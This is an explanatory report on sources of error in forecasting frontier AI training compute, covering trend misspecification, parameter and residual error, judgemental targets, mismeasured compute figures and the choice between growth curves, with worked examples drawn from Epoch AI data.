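# Sources of error in forecasting frontier AI training compute

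## What a compute forecast predicts and the four ways it can be wrong

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Since about 2010, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown several-fold each year. Forecasters try to predict how far that growth will go because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, calls training compute the best predictor of broad AI capabilities. Its analysis of data up to May 2024 attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale.

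People easily confuse FLOP, a total count of operations, with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A chip that runs continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a hundred days. Ten thousand such chips would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

### Why forecasters use a log scale

Training compute spans too wide a range to compare directly or to plot on a linear axis, where nearly every model from before 2020 would be hard to tell from zero. The earliest entry in Epoch AI's table of models, a small vision network from the University of Montreal in May 2010, took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train. Google's language model PaLM, from April 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about seven billion times as much.

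On a base-10 log axis, one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line. Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are also the same size, so a forecast of double the actual compute and a forecast of half of it both miss by 0.3 OOM.

Published growth rates may be given as a yearly multiple, as orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by log₁₀ g OOM a year and doubles every 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g months. Epoch's figure for models since 2010 is 4.4x a year, which is 0.64 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months.

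### The record, the top ten and the count above a threshold

Forecasts of "frontier compute" can refer to three quantities. The first is the record run, which is the largest known training run at a given date. The second is the running top ten, which includes every model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. "Frontier model" here means a model in this group. The third is the number of models whose training compute exceeds some fixed number of FLOP.

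Readers can compare them over the same eighteen months in Epoch's table. The tenth-largest model is the threshold for entering the top ten, and the counts come from tallying the table's rows.

| Date | Record run | Tenth-largest model | Models above 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 2.1 × 10²² | 3 |
| End of 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ (FLAN) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11 |
| Late June 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 22 |

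Over the whole period, the record grew eightfold and the threshold for the top ten grew seventeenfold. The timing also differed, with most of the record's growth coming in one burst. OpenAI's GPT-3 held first place from May 2020 until August 2021, when AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 narrowly passed it. Three weeks later, Google's FLAN raised the record more than fivefold. Because the record rises in jumps, a smooth curve through it will be wrong on most days even if it is right on average.

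The levels differ as well. In late June 2022 the middle of the top ten was near 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of PaLM's figure. That gap is 0.6 OOM, or roughly a year of growth at Epoch's rate, so a forecaster who uses a line fitted to the top ten to predict the record will be about a year late, even if the line is accurate for the top ten. Epoch found that its growth rates change little whether it defines the frontier as the top one, the top twenty or anything between, so a forecaster can fairly safely apply a growth rate from one definition to another, but not a level.

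Revising a single estimate can also change which model held the compute record, though it would barely move a trend fitted to dozens of models. Epoch's analysis of data to May 2024 lists Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and NVIDIA model from October 2021, among the record-breaking systems, but in Epoch's table FLAN, from five weeks earlier, has more than twice as much compute.

Different users need forecasts of different quantities. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Regulators who set such a threshold need to know how many models will cross it and when, which depends as much on how many developers are close behind the leader as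 on the leader. Someone asking when a model of unprecedented size will first appear needs a forecast of the record run. Researchers who forecast AI capabilities more often start from the trend, and Epoch recommends a baseline of 4–5x growth a year, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

### The forecast equation

Most compute forecasts fit one expression:

log C(t) = f(t; θ) + ε

C(t) is the training compute of a model released at time t. The curve f describes the trend, and θ contains the constants that define the curve. ε is the difference, on the log scale, between the model's actual compute and the curve. In the simplest case f is a straight line, a + bt, where a is the starting level and b is the growth in OOM per year. A line with a kink also needs a second slope and a break date, so θ then has four entries.

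Some forecasters constrain f by using judgement to choose a value J for some future date T, then bending f so that it passes through log J on that date. J might be a ceiling on what anyone will pay for, or simply a figure that seems plausible for 2030. Here, "target" means J, an assumed future value, not the quantity being forecast or a goal that anyone is trying to reach.

To see where each kind of error enters, suppose a forecast starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (about 4x) a year. After five years, it reaches 10²⁸ FLOP.

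Model misspecification is an error in f. For example, the forecaster assumes steady growth, but after the second year a shortage of money or chips halves growth to 0.3 OOM a year. Compute then reaches only about 1.3 × 10²⁷, and the forecast is eight times too high.

Parameter estimation error occurs when the curve has the right shape but the estimate of θ is wrong. For example, growth might be steady at 0.7 OOM a year when the forecast assumed 0.6. This can happen if the historical data were too few or too noisy to distinguish the two rates. Compute would then reach 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about three times the forecast. This error grows with the forecast horizon.

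Residual variation, ε, is how far an individual model's compute falls from the trend. For example, the trend may pass through 10²⁸ as predicted, while the model trained that year uses 2 × 10²⁸ because its developer had a bigger cluster or trained for longer. The forecast then misses by 0.3 OOM, and a forecast made only one year ahead could miss by just as much.

An error in judgemental target-setting is an error in J. Suppose a forecaster expects investors to lose patience and sets the five-year value at 10²⁷, which lowers forecast growth to 0.4 OOM a year. If investors stay and growth continues at 0.6 OOM a year, the forecast will be ten times too low. This can happen even if the fit to past data was perfect, because the past data did not determine J.

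These errors are harder to tell apart in real forecasts than in invented examples. A forecaster who extends a straight line and misses a slowdown has chosen the wrong curve, but a straight line is also a kinked line with two equal slopes, so the same mistake can be described as putting the wrong slope into the right curve. A single outcome is also not enough to tell which error occurred. Epoch extrapolated from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and got 10²⁵ FLOP at 4x growth a year and 3 × 10²⁵ at 5x. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-4, but Epoch estimates 2 × 10²⁵. That fits either a 4x trend with GPT-4 somewhat above the line or a 5x trend with GPT-4 somewhat below it. Separating the two takes many models, or several forecasts made at different dates.

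The equation also treats C(t) as known, but recorded compute can be wrong. This measurement error distorts both the data used to estimate θ and the outcome later used to judge the forecast.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a parameter, such as the growth rate. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation, such as the compute of a model released in 2028, with a stated probability. The prediction interval has to be wider, because it includes the scatter of individual models as well as the doubt about the trend. If the curve has the right form, and the new model's scatter is independent of the data used for the fit, the two parts add as variances:

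variance of the forecast error = variance of the estimated trend at time t + variance of ε

More data shrink the trend term, while the scatter term stays however long the record becomes.

Epoch fitted a straight line to the log of training compute for frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. It excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems whose training compute went mostly into simulated games. The fit gave growth of 5.3x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.9x to 5.7x, or about ±0.034 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Over a five-year forecast, this uncertainty in the slope grows to ±0.17 OOM, or a factor of 1.5 either way.

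The scatter around the line is much larger. Epoch also cross-validated the fit by repeatedly estimating the line from nine-tenths of the models and predicting the remaining tenth. The mean squared error was 0.53. If that is in squared OOM, a typical miss is 0.73 OOM. If the misses also follow a normal distribution, 90% of models should fall within 1.2 OOM of the line, a factor of 16 either way. Epoch doesn't state this range; it is calculated here from Epoch's error figure. It probably overstates pure scatter, since the squared error also includes error from fitting a single straight line to fourteen years of history. Even so, quoting "4.9x to 5.7x a year" as the uncertainty about the next big model leaves out most of that uncertainty.

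Both kinds of interval assume that the curve is correct. In Epoch's data, the training compute of frontier models released between 2010 and June 2020 grew by 6.9x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 5.9x to 8.0x. Epoch's preferred estimate for growth after 2018 is 4.2x a year, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The intervals do not overlap, so a forecaster in mid-2020 who trusted the earlier one would have ruled out the growth rate that Epoch now thinks was already under way. Epoch warns that the later slope and the date of the break depend on choices such as which outliers to drop, so the size of the gap is less certain than the intervals suggest.

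### Where the four sources come from

The fourfold division comes from statistical demography, where forecasters of births and deaths ran into the same limit on their intervals. *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, a 2008 review by Booth and Tickle, notes that the main extrapolative methods estimate parameter uncertainty and random error but do not cover errors from model misspecification and informed judgement. These are the same four sources under slightly different names. According to the review, the statisticians Juha Alho and Bruce Spencer had already combined misspecification, judgement and parameter estimation in a single error model in 1985. "Informed judgement" is the broader term and covers any expert adjustment to a forecast. Demographers call the narrower practice of fixing a future value "targeting", in which the forecaster assumes, say, a life expectancy for a future date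 and specifies a path towards it.

Demographers had classified forecast errors before that. Hoem (1973) sorted them by level in *Levels of error in population forecasts*, written for Norway's statistical office, with a separate section on estimation and registration errors. Registration errors are mistakes in the recorded data, the equivalent of a wrong compute figure.

The division applies fairly easily to compute, but demographers have had an easier subject. Booth and Tickle note that mortality research has benefited from the relative stability of the process and its rates of change. They also cite Alho and Spencer's recommendation that the data series be longer than the forecast horizon, preferably two or three times as long. Under that rule, Epoch's series from 2010 to May 2024 would support a forecast of five to seven years, or two to three years if only the period since the 2018 slowdown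 counts as the same process.

Economists classify forecast errors differently. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources. Two of them are errors in estimated coefficients, which match parameter estimation error. Changes in the variance of the errors and errors that accumulate over the horizon roughly correspond to residual variation. The list includes mismeasured data as a separate source but omits judgement, although the same paper reports evidence that judgement improves economic forecasts, often through corrections that bring a model back in line with the data at the time of forecasting.

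The largest difference concerns misspecification. Hendry and Clements distinguish between a model that was wrong from the start and one that described the past well until the world changed. They conclude that sudden shifts in intercepts and trends harm forecasts most, and that a wrong trend, a badly estimated one or mismeasured data can do similar harm when the effect resembles such a shift. The fourfold division puts both kinds of model under one heading. The distinction matters for compute because forecasters using better statistical methods might have caught the first kind of error in advance but could not have caught the second.

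It also affects where a forecast should start. Hendry and Clements show that after a sudden jump in level, a line fitted to the whole history keeps producing errors, while a forecast that adds expected growth to the latest observation recovers at once. Epoch's extrapolation from GPT-3 uses the second method, but this carries the starting model's own ε forward. If GPT-3 was 0.3 OOM above the trend, every later point on the extrapolated line is about twice as high as it should be.

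## Errors in the compute figures themselves

Every trend line and growth rate discussed so far depends on recorded values of training compute. Developers publish few of these values, so outside researchers estimate most of them, either from a model's size and training data or from the hardware used to train it.

### Counting operations

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

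training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a model is trained on the same text twice, those tokens count twice. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters.

The shortcut is accurate enough for work on a log scale. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, uses the example of the Transformer, a translation model that Google researchers described in 2017. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model had about 210 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, so the shortcut gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, about a third too high. Nearly all of the difference comes from the embedding tables, where the model looks numbers up instead of multiplying them.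 The error is 0.13 OOM, which is small compared with the error from guessing an undisclosed parameter count.

### Counting chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, given the time it spends waiting for memory and other chips. Epoch puts it at 30–50% for most large training runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. Because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation, Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting operations when it can.

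A chip's peak speed is higher for number formats that use fewer bits, and it can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations (FP8) a second as 16-bit ones (FP16 or BF16). OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, but didn't report the format. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and FP16, which has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on that chip. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical model that trained for a week on one V100, Epoch reckons that the unreported format and chip settings could change the estimate fourfold.

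When the hardware is also unknown, Epoch can estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This assumes that developers get about the same capability from each unit of compute. If a developer trains more efficiently, its models score higher for the same compute, and the method overestimates how much they used. Epoch tried to limit this error for leading language models from 2024 by comparing them only with models that were at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

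### A worked estimate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without describing its architecture, so its training compute can't be estimated by counting operations, but the company did describe the cluster. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described Astra's training as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", the chips that do most AI training. 吕 (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company used these GPUs for pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, at its Stargate site in Texas.

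The Next Web (2026) identified the hardware from a post by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who wrote of more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in NVLink72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* has the right unit in its headline but calls the GPUs server racks in the text. A database entry based on the text would overstate the compute by a factor of 72, or 1.9 OOM. The word "chips" is also slightly ambiguous, because NVIDIA sells some Grace Blackwell units with two GPUs each.

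The remaining inputs are guesses. A Blackwell GPU's peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. With 100,000 GPUs, BF16, 40% utilisation and 90 days, the calculation is:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The next table repeats it for other plausible inputs. All values are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the percentages are utilisation.

| Training time | BF16, 30% | BF16, 40% | BF16, 50% | FP8, 30% | FP8, 40% | FP8, 50% |
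|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| 90 days | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| 150 days | 9.7 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 25.9 | 32.4 |

The largest value is about eight times the smallest, a spread of 0.9 OOM, though every cell uses the same cluster. Changing the format alone affects the result more than varying utilisation across its whole usual range.

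Epoch's estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest for any model in its database, according to Our World in Data, a research site that republishes Epoch's figures. That falls inside the table's range, but the agreement is weak evidence because very different training runs could produce the same total. At 40% utilisation, 109 days in BF16 would produce 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and so would 54 days in FP8. The table also doesn't account for the possibility that there were more GPUs than the minimum Brockman gave, that some didn't run for the whole period, or that training after pretraining added to the total. This uncertainty affects trend forecasts too, because Astra's place in the record matters for judging them.

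### Confidence bands and missing figures

Epoch grades each entry in its database by how far off it could be. The grades correspond to 90% intervals, from which we calculated the standard deviations below, assuming errors are normally distributed on the log scale.

| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 0.29 OOM | A technical paper gives the chips and training time |
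| Likely | 10x either way | 0.61 OOM | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data centre |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 0.91 OOM | The compute of models with similar capabilities |

A "likely" grade for Astra would mean an interval from 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" because it depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration. The grades can overstate uncertainty about compute because each one reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor grade because its dataset is undisclosed.

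Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most of the values in the usual chart of compute over time are indirect estimates. On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 "notable" models in Epoch's database. About half of them, including many of the newest leading models, had no compute figure. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

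These gaps can bias a trend based on the ten models trained with the most compute. If the third-ranked model's compute is undisclosed, the eleventh-ranked model takes a place in the recorded top ten, and the group's average is too low. If more large models were missing in recent years, the end of the trend line would be too low and growth would look slower than it was. But some missing models may be smaller, so a forecaster who assumes each one used as much compute as a rival's flagship could overestimate growth.

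Models must also be notable to be counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists Epoch's criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them. It qualifies if training it cost more than $1 million, if more than a million people used it each month, if it beat the previous state of the art, or if it was widely cited or historically important. Models that cost less to train must therefore meet one of the other criteria. Epoch AI warns that models with less compute are less likely to qualify or to have public documentation, so its projections of how many models will pass a given compute threshold will increasingly undercount them as the threshold falls behind the frontier. This bias most affects counts and averages of all notable models. It matters less for the top ten by compute, which small models would not have entered.

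### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of the company's training compute. He posted on X that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that some used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thought people generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute.

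On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the compute figure comes from this article or only from McCandlish's post. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) takes the figure from the post and credits Kaplan with the explanation that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capabilities than larger training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to Kaplan's article. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, does the same and quotes part of the wording. The figure probably appears in both the article and the post.

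The compute figure probably also includes reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training. This secondhand report is the most direct evidence on the point. The figure appears to leave out compute for experiments and for generating training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that these still need vast amounts of compute, and he considered the compute used by a single training run separately.

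Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In a note posted by Willison (2025), the company denied that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a 10²⁶ FLOP model and put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. The newer statement covers many more models, but it gives only an upper limit for most of them and no measured figure for any. It also applies only to Anthropic. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the company cannot see its rivals' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. So it would be a mistake to cut every developer's estimate by the same factor.

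Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models were initially trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8. Nesov revised the guess in a reply to backslashN the day after the disclosure. The table compares the two versions, with the last two rows calculated here from Nesov's inputs.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
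| Hardware | 50,000 H100 chips | 25,000 H100 chips |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Nesov's estimate fell by a factor of about four, or 0.6 OOM. The hardware method gives the same result. Halving the number of chips halves the compute, and moving from FP8 to BF16 halves it again, because an H100 performs half as many BF16 operations a second. With 40% utilisation and 90 days, both methods give roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the earlier guess and just under 8 × 10²⁵ for the new one. Because the methods agree for either set of inputs, their agreement did not show which guess was right. The evidence that favoured the lower one was a statement from Anthropic.

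The correction also lowered a forecast by a factor of four. Nesov had expected a 2027 frontier model to start with 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8, but now guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in BF16 for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027.

Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which the word "most" allows, but by how much is still guesswork. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran in FP8 for three months at 40% utilisation. When discussing the disclosure, Nesov used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 as a working figure for Fable 5.0.

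### Disagreements about what to count

Some compute figures would still differ even if developers published everything, because researchers have not agreed on what to count. Epoch's estimation guide and its 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* both put fine-tuning, or further training after pretraining, in a separate column. But Epoch's field description, as reproduced by Our World in Data, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The two rules give nearly the same total for a 2021 language model with little fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, including it would double the total.

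The rule for what counts as training compute can change the direction of the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run, and by that count GPT-5 used less compute. Epoch thinks the order would probably reverse if the total included experiments, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

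Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because developers often train one model on text generated by another. Generating a token takes a single forward pass, or about two operations for each active parameter of the generating model, while training on it takes about six for each active parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model has three times as many active parameters, generating a token takes as much compute as training on it. Including that compute would then double the total for a model trained entirely on such text, assuming the developer used each token once and discarded none. In guidance issued in 2025, the European Commission favoured counting data curation and the "teacher" models that developers use to train smaller ones.

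Developers can also resume pretraining on an old model and release the result as a new one. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, then another 2 × 10²⁵ to produce its successor. The successor's compute is 10²⁶ FLOP if the earlier training is included and 2 × 10²⁵ if it isn't. Epoch includes the compute of any pretrained model used as a component. This gives a sensible total for each release, but several releases may then share most of their compute, and a trend fit that treats them as independent observations will look more precise than it is.

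Number formats are another source of error. Epoch counts an FP8 operation and a BF16 operation equally, without adjusting for how useful each might be, so outsiders who estimate compute from hardware must know which format the developer used. FP8 is usually twice as fast as BF16 on older NVIDIA chips, but by Nesov's figures it is 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin chips. Guessing the wrong format would therefore cause an error of 0.64 OOM on Rubin, compared with the usual 0.3 OOM on older chips.

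### Why some errors cancel and others change the growth rate

Let m be the error in a model's recorded compute on the log scale, positive when the record is too high. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, these errors change the slope by:

slope error = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)mᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the release date of model i, and t̄ is the average release date. If the errors are unrelated to release date, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel in the numerator, but they still add to the scatter around the trend. If every record had the error of a "likely" estimate, a true scatter of 0.5 OOM would look like 0.79 OOM, because the variances add (0.25 + 0.37 = 0.62).

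Epoch's fit to May 2024 gives a rough test of its bands. The fit's cross-validated mean squared error was 0.53, presumably in squared orders of magnitude, but independent "speculative" errors alone would contribute about 0.83. So either most of the models in that fit had better evidence than "speculative" or the bands are too wide.

A constant error also leaves the estimated growth rate unchanged. If every record were three times too high, the line would move up by 0.48 OOM and keep its slope. Errors that change over time do distort the growth rate. Suppose true compute grows by 4x a year for five years, with six records, one at the start and one at the end of each year. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows the growth rate a forecaster would find if only the newest records were three times too high, and how far off a forecast for five years later would be.

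| Method and error | Measured growth | Forecast is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the first and last records; last one tripled | 5.0x a year | 9x |
| Fit a line to all six records; last one tripled | 4.7x a year | 3.9x |
| Fit a line to all six records; last two tripled | 5.1x a year | 9.5x |

If compute truly grows 4x a year, it grows 1,024-fold over five years. If the last record is three times too high, comparing the first and last records gives 3,072-fold growth, or 5.0x a year. A forecaster who extrapolates from the last record at that rate starts three times too high and adds another factor of three over the next five years. If the last record were three times too low instead, measured growth would be 3.2x a year.

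A longer history reduces the problem. With fifteen yearly records, tripling the last one raises the fitted rate only from 4.0x to 4.1x. Trends fitted only to recent years are more affected, and forecasters care about those most when they suspect that growth has changed pace. A bootstrap interval made by resampling the models won't reveal the bias, because the samples are drawn from the same inflated records.

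Errors in compute estimates are likely to change over time. Developers of leading models disclose less than they used to, so recent figures rely more on guesswork. Better algorithms let newer models reach a given benchmark score with less compute, so estimates based on these scores can increasingly overstate compute unless researchers keep updating the comparison models. Reinforcement learning makes such estimates even harder. 机器之心, citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. An outsider looking only at the scores might have inferred much larger pretraining runs.

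Other errors make compute estimates too low. A company's count of "more than 100,000" GPUs is a lower limit, and an estimate that covers only pretraining misses later stages of training. The Anthropic disclosure is evidence that one company's compute was overestimated, but it isn't enough to show that the recorded frontier trend as a whole is too steep, especially as the models with the highest recorded compute come from other companies.

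### How to check a trend for these errors

The simplest check is to refit the trend using only figures that developers disclosed. Our World in Data explains that Epoch labels each figure as reported by the developer or as estimated from operations, hardware, cost or benchmarks. If growth is much slower among the disclosed figures, recent estimates may be too high. But companies that disclose may also train smaller models, so the forecaster should compare the same developers and years where possible. A better test is to hide disclosed figures, estimate them from other public facts, and see whether the errors change with release date. The forecaster can also use Anthropic's "below 10²⁶" as an upper limit in a statistical fit, which wastes less information than dropping the model or inventing an exact value, but must first decide which models the statement covers.

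Another check is to change each figure at random within its confidence band, refit the line and repeat this thousands of times. For fifty "likely" estimates spread evenly over five years with a growth rate of 4x, independent errors alone would put the fitted growth rate between roughly 3.2x and 5.0x in 90% of trials. This range is calculated here from Epoch's band. Adding it to an interval from the original scatter would count some of the error twice, because the recorded figures already contain it. Forecasters should also shift groups of figures together, such as all the recent estimates that assume FP8, because independent changes mostly cancel and so understate the effect of a mistaken assumption that many estimates share.

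Finally, forecasters can compare versions of the database. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch redefined its confidence grades as 90% intervals in June 2024 and clarified its criterion for frontier models in May 2025. Epoch earlier estimated that training compute had grown 4.4x a year since 2010, while Our World in Data's December 2026 summary gives roughly 4.3x for notable models. The difference would change a five-year forecast by about 12%. It could come from revised figures, newly added models or two more years of releases. Forecasters can isolate the revisions by fitting the old and new figures for the same set of models. Our World in Data's chart uses a copy of Epoch's data from 26 November 2026, eight days before Anthropic's disclosure, so that copy can serve as a baseline when Epoch next revises its Claude entries.

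## Choosing the wrong growth curve

Even with a perfect record of past training compute, a forecaster has to choose which shape of curve to extend. Several shapes fit the data since 2010 reasonably well but give very different forecasts for five years ahead.

### Four curves for the same data

Epoch AI fitted four curves to data up to May 2024. The table gives their standard forms, where logs are base 10, t is in years and τ is the date of a break.

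| Curve | log C(t) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | a + bt | Constant |
| Exponential with a change of slope | a + bt before τ, then a + bτ + b₂(t − τ) | Changes once |
| Exponential with a jump | a + bt before τ, then a₂ + b₂(t − τ) | Can change once, along with the level |
| Hyperbolic | h − p log(t* − t) | Rises continuously until t* |

When only the slope changes, the two lines meet at the break. If a jump is allowed, compute can also move abruptly to a new level there, as it would if companies suddenly decided to spend ten times as much on their largest models.

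In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose compute is growing 4x a year now and the formula reaches infinity at t*, ten years away. After five years, compute will have grown almost 15,000-fold and will be growing 16x a year. Steady growth of 4x a year would give only a 1,024-fold increase. The two forecasts differ by 1.2 OOM, although both start from the same growth rate.

Compute can't become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe a limited period, but the longer history gives some reason to consider one. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Growth therefore appears to speed up in data that starts in 1952, although it appears to slow down in data that starts in 2010 and covers only frontier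 models.

### Scoring the curves

A curve with more constants can nearly always get closer to past data, so analysts need a way to tell whether the extra constants are worth having. One is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If the scatter around the curve is normal, then apart from a term that is the same for every curve:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of AI models in the data, RSS is the sum of their squared distances from the curve, and k is the number of constants. A lower BIC is better. With 90 models, each extra constant adds 4.5 points, so it lowers the BIC only if it reduces RSS by more than about 5%. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of more than 10 points is very strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

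The other method is k-fold cross-validation, which Epoch also used to measure the error of its straight line. The analyst divides the AI models into k groups, or folds, usually at random, and predicts each fold from a curve fitted to the others. The method needs no explicit penalty, because a constant that only follows noise in the fitted models won't help predict the models left out.

Epoch AI used both methods, with ten folds. It also drew 1,000 bootstrap samples at random from the original AI models, so some models appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. It then counted how often each curve had a lower BIC than the simple exponential.

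### Epoch's comparison of May 2024

For models in the running top ten, both curves with a break had a lower BIC than the simple exponential in every bootstrap sample. This was true with or without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch left out of its preferred fit. In the next table, "error" means the mean squared error from cross-validation. BIC values are comparable only within a column, because the two columns use different data.

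| Curve | BIC, with AlphaGo | BIC, without | Error, with AlphaGo | Error, without | Latest growth, with AlphaGo | Latest growth, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 239.3 | 222.4 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 5.3x | 5.3x |
| Change of slope | 201.4 | 201.5 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| Jump | 195.1 | 203.2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 4.4x | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | 261.6 | 1.02 | 0.76 | – | – |

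All the best-fitting breaks fell between January and August 2018, though those dates are themselves uncertain.

The trend very probably bent, but knowing that barely helps to predict the compute of a model from the same period. Without the AlphaGo systems, allowing a change of slope improves the BIC by 21 points, which is very strong evidence by the rule of thumb, but it reduces the cross-validated error only from 0.53 to 0.51. If those figures are in squared OOM, the typical miss falls from 0.73 to 0.71 OOM. The curve with a jump does slightly worse than the straight line.

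The kinked line's win in every bootstrap sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. A bootstrap sample repeats some models, and the BIC counts the copies as new evidence, which favours curves with more constants. Every sample is also drawn from the same history and tested against the same list of curves. Epoch's list had no curve for a gradual slowdown, and a kinked line would beat a straight one even if growth had slowed gradually over several years. The result is good evidence against constant growth since 2010, but weaker evidence of an abrupt change in 2018.

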